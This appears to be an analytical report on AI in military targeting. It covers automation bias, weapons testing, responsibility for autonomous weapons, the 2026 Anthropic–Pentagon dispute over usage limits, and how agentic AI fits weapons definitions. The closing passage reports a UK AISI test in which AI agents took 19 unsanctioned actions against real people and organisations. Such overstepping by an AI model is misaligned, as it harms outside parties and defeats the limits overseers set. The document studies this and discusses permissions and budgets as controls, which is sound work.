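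The Minab school strike was still unresolved on 16 September, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in the US Congress, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Witnesses testified that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning was about AI targeting in general and is not evidence of what caused the strike.

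### People err without machines too

Officers made terrible mistakes long before programs proposed targets to them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes one of his own. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

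No machine had recommended a target, and Ramos had experienced soldiers, radio contact and air support. His sources all agreed, but they may not have been independent. Once the intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy, the snipers and the gunners could easily have misidentified the same moving group, in which case the three reports were little better evidence than one.

Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a person at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

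His story supports the first of these views better than the second. It shows that a well-informed person can get a decision badly wrong. That is a reason to help the person, but it does not by itself show that a machine would have done worse. His case against letting machines decide depends on a separate claim that software matches patterns but cannot judge intent from context. This may well be true on the streets he describes, but establishing it would require comparing people and machines in the same conditions.

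Human error is therefore a good argument against keeping AI out of targeting altogether. Joseph Votel, another retired American general, favours using AI to select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Human error is a weaker argument for quick approval. A machine that makes mistakes less often than an analyst but proposes many more targets can still make more mistakes in total. And if the reviewer only repeats what the machine has found, the force gets the machine's accuracy without the second opinion it claims to have.

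### What an approver needs

Time to check is the condition people mention most, and some evidence suggests that it matters. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who received AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews had a minute or less to discover a mistake. At Minab, by CNN's account, there was time to check because the building could not move, but commanders chose not to use it.

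The case for giving approvers independent information is stronger. In the easier rounds of the West Point study, cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide and usually resisted wrong advice. In the hardest rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, and they had no way to tell whether the advice was right. An officer who checks a proposed target against the same database that produced it is in a similar position. At Minab, a recent photograph of the schoolyard would probably have helped more than another signature. Approvers also need to know how often the system is wrong in conditions like the current ones, since cadets adjusted their trust when they learned how well an adviser had been tested.

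Researchers have done the least testing on the freedom to refuse. Participants in both experiments could reject advice without penalty, and no commander was waiting for a target list. Kahn and colleagues concede that senior officers could write standing procedures that direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie with those officers. A force could test whether its own reviewers are free to refuse by inserting known errors into the queue during exercises and counting how many they reject. If reviewers approve nearly all the errors, their approval of real targets is not a safeguard.

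## Can testing show what a weapon will do, and who answers when it does something else?

A commander who makes every decision before launch has to predict what the weapon will do. Both sides of the debate accept this. Horowitz wants an informed decision before anyone uses force, and the ICRC wants to ban weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. Most of what a commander knows about a weapon comes from tests, so those decisions can only be as well informed as the tests allow.

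### Why learned recognition is harder to predict

The Mark 24 torpedo followed simple rules. It steered towards the louder side and stayed below a set depth. Because its behaviour depended only on noise and depth, testers could try high, low and middling values of each and reasonably expect similar behaviour in between. Homing weapons with simple rules still hit the wrong targets, as a missile did when it struck the freighter Jagvivek in 1988. But the Navy could explain that accident within days, because a missile that steers towards radar echoes may steer towards any ship.

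Engineers train software to recognise a tank by giving it labelled pictures. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the software, called weights, until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes the rules it follows. A model may have millions or billions of weights, according to *Winning by the Rules*, an article on weapons reviews (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Even an engineer who can see every weight usually cannot work out how the software will classify a launcher half buried in snow, so the practical way to find out is to test it on one.

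Testers cannot show learned software every scene it might meet. Light, weather, viewing angle, camouflage and battle damage all change how a target looks, and they combine in more ways than anyone could list. An enemy will also look for decoys. Both sides understand why chaff works on a radar seeker, but an enemy may find by chance a paint pattern that fools the software for reasons neither side understands.

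If testers run n independent trials without a mistake, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 clean trials, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These limits hold only if the test scenes resemble the ones the weapon will meet. Suppose testers have established the one-in-10,000 limit, but one scene in 20 in actual use is of a kind they left out, and the software gets a fifth of those wrong. Its real error rate is then at least 1 per cent, 100 times that limit.

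Test results also apply to only one version of the software. Wood and Hamilton point out that forces have good reason to retrain a model on recent pictures from the war, but that even small changes to the data or the training can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to work out. They link to a 2025 example of a language model that researchers had trained on sloppy computer code. That model is very different from one that processes images from a seeker's camera, so the example illustrates the general danger of retraining but does not show how often a weapon would go wrong.

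Learned recognition may still be more accurate than earlier homing methods. The Bat glide bomb homed on docks by mistake, and software that can tell a dock from a ship would be a great improvement. A commander might therefore get a weapon that makes fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to foresee.

### What the Pentagon requires of tests

The testing rules in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive apply no matter how a service buys a weapon. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the weapon does that nobody designed it to do. The directive's definition of failure covers human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations as well as faults in the code. A service must therefore consider a successful decoy when it judges the weapon's reliability.

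After initial operational testing, the service must collect data from the weapon and test further changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. A simulator could run 30,000 trials quickly, but it would contain only the scenes its programmers thought to include.

The directive describes a weapon as moving between "operating states", which might include searching, tracking and attacking. If an update adds or changes a state, the head of the Pentagon's central testing office can order tests of how the weapon behaves in that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again.

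This approach suits software with fixed rules better than software that learns. Retraining might change which images move the weapon from searching to attacking without changing the list of states. Officials could reasonably retest the whole weapon after such a change, but the directive allows them not to.

It also gives the under secretary for research the job of overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets none itself.

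### A smaller testing office

The central testing office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks the services' weapons. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poor testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, saying that some of its functions were redundant and that it slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

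The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the Pentagon's testing-oversight office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) puts the starting size at 94 employees, and a letter from two Democrats in Congress puts it at 126 civilian posts. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. According to GAO, the land-warfare team went from 19 posts to four and had only five by January, although a seeker's camera faces the most clutter on the ground.

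Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, including some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The staff know the work, but they also have an interest in a larger office. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, because the services would still do their own testing.

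The directive requires testing regardless of this office, but independent checking largely depends on it. The letter from Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that in February 2026 the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier, a faster purchasing route. Some of the testing office's staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid certain tests.

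*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) and the letter both report that the office had removed all its public reports from its website by the end of July 2026. Those reports were one of the few places where the public could read how a weapon had performed in realistic tests. Without them, outsiders also find it harder to learn whether learned recognition works outside the conditions its makers chose.

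### Whether to speed up the reviews

Slow reviews can also endanger people. If testing takes longer than the supplier needs to produce the next version, soldiers will be using a model trained on outdated battlefield conditions. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Faster approval makes relatively good sense for these weapons because the drones they target have no crew and attackers change their methods often, although the weapons could still hit a friendly aircraft.

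Wood and Hamilton accept that the process is too slow but doubt that cutting rules will fix it. Many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them fatal, and reforming the paperwork does not make a learned model quicker to test. They also think a review that begins only when the weapon is ready comes too late, because a defect found then may force the company to redo every version built since the defect was introduced.

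They propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to advise on request. Evidence for the reviews would then build up while engineers were still designing the weapon. The reviews include a legal review, which the United States has carried out as a matter of policy since 1974.

The proposal should catch some problems earlier. It also fits an earlier GAO finding, quoted in the letter from Congress, that most Pentagon weapons spending falls under policies that largely fail to involve testers early. It helps less when a system is retrained, because each new version still needs its own trials. An adviser who helped shape a weapon may also be reluctant to criticize it. The plan therefore works best alongside a strong independent tester, but the Pentagon has just made its own much smaller.

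### Sparrow's argument

Even thorough testing will miss something, and then someone has to answer for the result. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody fairly could if the weapon were sufficiently autonomous. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The AI understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime.

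Sparrow starts from the premise that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. He writes that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts cannot punish war crimes if they cannot identify who is responsible. Sparrow accepts that the occasional accident may leave nobody to hold responsible, but he objects to weapons that *typically* do so.

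He then considers who that person might be. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong target, the buyer took on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

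The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow concedes that the same reasoning covers weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks it fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it, and punishing the officer would mean punishing someone for another agent's decision.

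Sparrow argues that the machine itself could be held responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. A machine that could suffer in a morally serious way would be a person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to bear the blame. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. In his view, requiring a person to approve each attack would not fully solve the problem if that person relied on an AI's account of what was there.

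### The replies

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison with child soldiers to reach the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, armed abducted children, and few people would hesitate to hold him responsible for the killings they carried out. They argue that giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is itself wrong, and so is releasing a machine that is not fit for the task, even if the officer who releases it cannot control each choice it makes.

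This is a good answer when the officer knew or should have known that the machine was unfit. It also shows that an officer can be to blame without controlling each act. It helps less when the officer had good reason to trust the machine.

Lawyers have looked to superior responsibility, the doctrine that punishes commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* points out that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between two people, and that control over a weapon is of a different kind. An officer could still be guilty as the person who used the weapon, but prosecutors would then have to prove the officer's own fault. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* instead divides responsibility across the whole chain of command.

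A state can be held responsible even when no individual is. Under a rule that dates back to the 1907 Hague Convention, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if they break the laws of war. Victims can therefore claim against the state without having to identify the officer or engineer at fault. However, compensation does not punish anyone, and the state owes it only if someone broke the law.

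Engineers and officials can also be at fault long before the attack. Simpson and Müller compare a weapon to a bridge. Regulators decide how reliable it must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers keep to the weight limit. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of them is responsible. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly blames any accountability gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not on the technology. On this view, testing records are important evidence because they can show who knew about a weakness and approved the weapon anyway.

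### A case in which everyone followed the rules

In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of this debate, Oimann (2023) separates easy cases, in which someone programmed or used the weapon to commit a crime, from hard cases, in which nobody acted intentionally or carelessly.

Suppose a drone that hunts missile launchers has passed both senior reviews. In tests it mistook one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, and officials accepted that rate. A commander sends it over a valley for half an hour, after reconnaissance that morning found no civilians. A family then drives in with irrigation pipes under a tarpaulin, a load no test had included, and the drone kills them.

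The commander has to account for the decision to launch, but has probably committed no crime. Attacking civilians is generally a war crime only if the attacker meant to do it, although some courts have also accepted recklessness. The state could choose to pay the relatives, but it probably owes them nothing in law, because the attack was lawful given what the commander knew. The engineers met the standard, so nobody can punish them for negligence.

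The standard itself may still be flawed. If one error in 1,000 was too many, or if the rules should have required tests on lorries with unusual loads, Simpson and Müller would hold the public authorities that set the requirements responsible. Investigators who checked only whether everyone had followed the rules would miss such a flaw.

If the standard was reasonable too, Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame when a sound bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood. Oimann objects that such views explain away the responsibility gap instead of closing it. Patrick Taylor Smith, whose work she discusses, replies that human soldiers also cause deaths that nobody answers for. On Sparrow's own terms, this drone is arguably closer to artillery than to his bomber, since people gave it its goal and it only misclassified an image. So his argument is weaker against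 a drone like this one than against the machines he imagined.

Simpson and Müller argue that using the drone would be justified if it put civilians at less risk than human forces would, and at as little risk as the technology allows. They compare civilians in a war to villagers who live below a dam. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers are better off if floods killed more of them before it was built. The family's death cannot show whether the drone meets this condition, just as one patient's bad reaction cannot show that a drug is unsafe. Someone has to count the drone's errors over many missions and compare them with those of human crews in similar places.

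Such a count would also change who is to blame the next time. Once a force knows that the drone mistakes covered pipes for a launcher, a commander who sends it over the same farmland cannot call a repeat of the mistake unforeseeable. But the commander must have heard about the first mistake, and Patriot crews in 2003 had not learned of misclassifications that testers had already seen. The record of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate committee's draft defence bill, which Liang described, could inform the next commander if someone is responsible for passing it on.

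## The 2026 dispute over AI companies' limits on military use

In February 2026, a supplier joined the argument over which decisions to leave to machines. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for two purposes, and the Pentagon tried to cut the company off from all military business. They disagreed about what Claude could safely do, but even more about who gets to decide that.

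### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave these agencies looser terms than it gave the public, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

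Anthropic's restrictions on military use caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks about a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

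Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

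Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### The ban and the two court cases

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it, a ban that would have covered work unrelated to defence. He formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

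The written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that a "hostile" company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

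| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the label under a military procurement law | The label under a government-wide procurement law |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocks the measures | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |

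In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no fair chance to respond. The military procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

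The Washington court was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk of the kind the law covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

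At a hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had worried that Claude was unpredictable, and one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to any large language model, so it does little to justify excluding one supplier while buying from its rivals. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

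Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. After Lin's decision, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). By then the Pentagon was already moving away from Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes officials' plans to finish within weeks. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In early December, the September ruling was still the D.C. Circuit's latest known decision in the case.

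### Reliability against the chain of command

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how Claude fails. It trained and tested the model, and Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess military operations. A language model can misjudge a situation in ways its makers did not intend, and the danger grows when it acts with little supervision. A missile maker that thought its seeker could not tell a frigate from a ferry would be right to say so before the sale. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

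This is a good reason to warn a customer, and perhaps to refuse a sale until tests show the model is good enough. It does not explain why the supplier's judgment should outrank the buyer's once the buyer has run its own tests. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, and the 2023 directive requires realistic tests of any weapon built around one. Anthropic also gave a reason that did not depend on test results, saying that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

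The Pentagon's best argument is that officers are accountable to an elected president and to military law, while a company's executives answer to neither voters nor commanders. Officers also need to know before a battle that their software will be available. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

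The most worrying evidence for this view comes from Michael, who told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A crew with a minute to stop a missile could not make that call. Michael said this arrangement gave Anthropic an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond the two limits, and Amodei had confirmed that he did not object to a past operation that one of his executives had asked about. Even so, a phone call is a poor way to handle an exception in wartime, and the Pentagon had good reason to reject that arrangement.

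The Pentagon's position is weaker on what "lawful" rules out. No American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore leave most limits beyond the law of war to the department. Michael, who led the negotiations, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A supplier might reasonably want a firmer assurance, especially after the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office.

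If the two sides could not agree, the Pentagon could have bought from another company. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The case for letting commanders decide how to use a weapon justifies changing suppliers, but not forbidding every defence contractor to deal with the old supplier.

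### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of the deal, since he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

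Whether he was right depends on the contract's wording. A clause saying that people remain responsible for the use of force would not by itself prevent a model from choosing targets, just as a commander's responsibility does not prevent a search weapon from choosing them. A clause that prohibited only what law and Pentagon policy already forbid would weaken whenever the Pentagon loosened its policy. To match Anthropic's limit, a contract would have to prohibit the use itself, even if the policy changed.

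Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, which makes such a clause hard for any laboratory to obtain. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

### Did they mean the same weapons?

Anthropic's terms referred to "lethal autonomous warfare". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes the same limit as covering "fully autonomous weapons", while the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* uses "fully autonomous lethal weapons". The directive defines none of these phrases. Its test is whether a weapon can select and engage targets by itself. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell used another description, saying the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according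 to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Suppose a commander puts Claude in charge of several armed drones and tells it to destroy any missile launcher it finds in a valley during the next half-hour. The directive would class this as an autonomous weapon and normally require senior review. Anthropic's terms would probably have forbidden it. But a person chose the valley, the time and the type of target, so the drones would not be operating "without human involvement" in the ordinary sense. Parnell could therefore sincerely say that the Pentagon had no interest in weapons without human involvement, even while the department insisted on keeping the option Anthropic wanted to rule out.

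If Claude picks out a launcher from intelligence reports and an officer approves the strike, the weapon is only semi-autonomous under the directive. Anthropic's terms allowed intelligence analysis, which Claude helped with during the war with Iran, so they may have allowed this too. But the company's worry about reliability still applies, because an officer who approves strikes in a hurry would catch few of Claude's mistakes. Anthropic's limit, like the directive, seems to depend on whether someone formally approves the target, but the quality of that approval matters more.

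The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" could reasonably include or exclude a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The gun is autonomous under the directive, but its usual target has nobody on board. Just Security warns that with terms this vague, companies and citizens may not understand the consequences of the positions they take.

### The June memorandum on suppliers

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, which also ordered the update of the directive, made the Pentagon's complaint the basis of a rule for every supplier. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or by other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of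 conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. This applies even when the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to the White House.

The rule against disabling a system is easy to defend, since no commander should have to rely on software that a company could switch off during a battle. The rule would also have changed very little for Anthropic, because the company had no such switch.

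The White House memorandum's effect on limits written into contracts is less clear. The Council on Foreign Relations reads it as ending contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, though its wording is less explicit. Under one of the memorandum's policies, military AI must be reliable, so a company that withheld a model it considered unreliable could claim to be following the memorandum.

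Limits can also come from training. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A trained refusal can stop a soldier as effectively as a switch, even though the company cannot turn it on or off after delivery. The memorandum is unclear on whether such a refusal counts as a company's power to prevent use.

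The memorandum also replaced one from the Biden administration, whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI. The new one has no equivalent, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group EPIC. The White House thus dropped limits on the government's own use of AI while making it harder for suppliers to impose any.

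### The case for Congress

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system once the military has it, but not who decides what the military may do with it. In his half of the commentary with Horowitz, he argues that this authority belongs with Congress. He wants lawmakers to write the revised rules on autonomous weapons and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, and to fund independent testing.

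A statute would answer the best objection on each side. Elected lawmakers rather than a company's executives would set the limit, and a defense secretary could not remove it by rewriting a directive. The limit would apply equally to every supplier's customers, so a company that asked for safeguards would not lose business to one that didn't. The Senate committee's draft defense bill shows how this might work. If the directive's senior reviews became law, fielding a weapon in breach of them would no longer be a "lawful use", so the Pentagon's own contract language would exclude it.

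Congress may still write a poor law. It never defined the "affirmative human decision" that its 1987 law on missile defences requires, and the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee could not say whether a person approved every strike on Iran. A law that merely required human involvement would be as ambiguous as Parnell's statement. To settle the dispute, Congress would have to specify whether a commander may send a model to find and attack targets that no person has yet seen, and what tests the model must pass first.

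## Do the weapons definitions fit general-purpose AI agents?

Claude, the model at the centre of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, is a general AI model rather than a weapon. Developers can turn such a model into an agent by giving it software tools and letting it plan and take many steps towards a goal. Armed forces could use these agents to plan strikes, move supplies or defend computer networks. Someone who gives an agent a goal must decide what to settle beforehand and what to leave to the machine, much as a commander does with a search weapon. The American definitions, however, were meant for machines that find and hit targets.

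An invented example shows where the definitions fit and where they don't. An intruder breaks into a military base's computer network. The duty officer tells an AI agent to end the intrusion and gives it administrator rights, so it can block internet addresses, delete user accounts and shut down machines. One of the network's 400 machines controls the pumps that deliver drugs to patients in the base hospital, but its name and traffic don't make that obvious.

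### Agents outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 would not cover this agent, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. The directive would normally require senior review for a drone that finds and attacks lorries, but not for an agent that could stop a hospital's pumps.

An agent that plans strikes might also fall outside the directive. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, discusses what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI would not only collect and correlate information but also "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". The agents would work alongside people and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear where agentic warfare would fall in the Pentagon's definitions.

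Whether an AI agent fits the definition depends partly on whether it proposes actions or executes them. An officer who approves an agent's proposal still selects the target, as with any other targeting software. If the agent sends its own orders to armed drones, the agent and the drones together can select and engage targets, which makes them an autonomous weapon system if officials treat them as one system. The directive does not settle whether they are one system, because it leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Department of Defense's general dictionary of military terms. Whoever decides what the system includes may therefore also decide whether it needs senior review.

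The department could remove both exclusions when it rewrites the directive. That would help only if the remaining clauses make sense for an agent.

### What counts as selecting a target

The duty officer chose an outcome, and the agent identifies every address, account and machine it acts on. The directive treats identifying a target as selecting it, so the agent selects its own targets and is autonomous by that test.

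The word "engage" is harder to apply, and the directive does not define it. A missile takes one action that matters, while the agent takes thousands of small ones, none of which resembles a launch. If "engaging" means doing anything to a machine, the agent does it all night, mostly without consequence, but if it means using force, the agent may never do it, even when it stops the pumps. A more useful reading would count any action whose harm nobody can readily undo. Someone would then have to list those actions in advance, which is feasible for an agent with three commands but much harder for one that can write and run its own programs.

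The officer could make the agent semi-autonomous by giving it a list, such as the 12 machines that a scan had just flagged. That is a discrete set, like a particular formation of tanks. An order to deal with "every compromised machine" describes a class, which does not count as a selected group under the directive. This class is even looser than "every T-72 tank", because engineers can load a tank's features beforehand, whereas the agent has to work out which machines the intruder controls. But a list goes out of date as the intruder moves around the network, as happens when the tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

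The exemptions from senior review fit the agent well. With the officer watching, it would be a supervised system that defends one base, acts only on equipment and faces an attack that may be too fast for people to stop. The Department of Defense also exempts autonomous weapons that use only "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", which might include jamming a radar, and switching off a computer seems similar. This exemption is reasonable when little else depends on the equipment, but shutting down the pump controller could kill a patient even though the agent used no physical force.

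### Permissions, budgets and time limits

The directive also requires a weapon to stay within its commander's limits on time and area. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the area limit is its permissions, meaning the machines it can reach and the commands it can use. Permissions can be stricter than a kill box because the network can block a forbidden command every time, whereas a drone with a navigation fault may drift across the boundary.

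However, an agent's actions can affect systems it has no permission to access. Suppose the staff know about the pump controller and deny the agent access to it. If the agent shuts down the server that checks passwords, the controller may still stop because it can no longer log in. Bombing a power station can affect a hospital in a similar way, but planners can usually find out which buildings a power station supplies. A base may have no complete record of which machines depend on which.

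A budget limits how many actions the agent may take. If the agent shut down k of the 400 machines at random, the chance that the pump controller was among them would be k/400, or 1.25 per cent for five machines and 25 per cent for 100. A real agent would not choose at random, and the risk would be higher if the controller ran old software that is easy to break into. The budget still caps the damage, and when the agent reaches it, the network can make the agent ask the officer before going further. The directive calls for the same thing when a weapon cannot stay within its limits.

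A time limit restricts an AI agent less than it restricts a drone. In half an hour, a drone can search a valley and perhaps make one attack, while an agent that sends ten commands a second can send 18,000.

These limits are dependable only if something other than the agent enforces them. The officer could tell the agent to leave the hospital's machines alone, but the agent would then have to decide which machines those were and whether the rule applied. A test in Britain suggests that instructions alone may not be enough.

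### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see the most they could do.

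In ten runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

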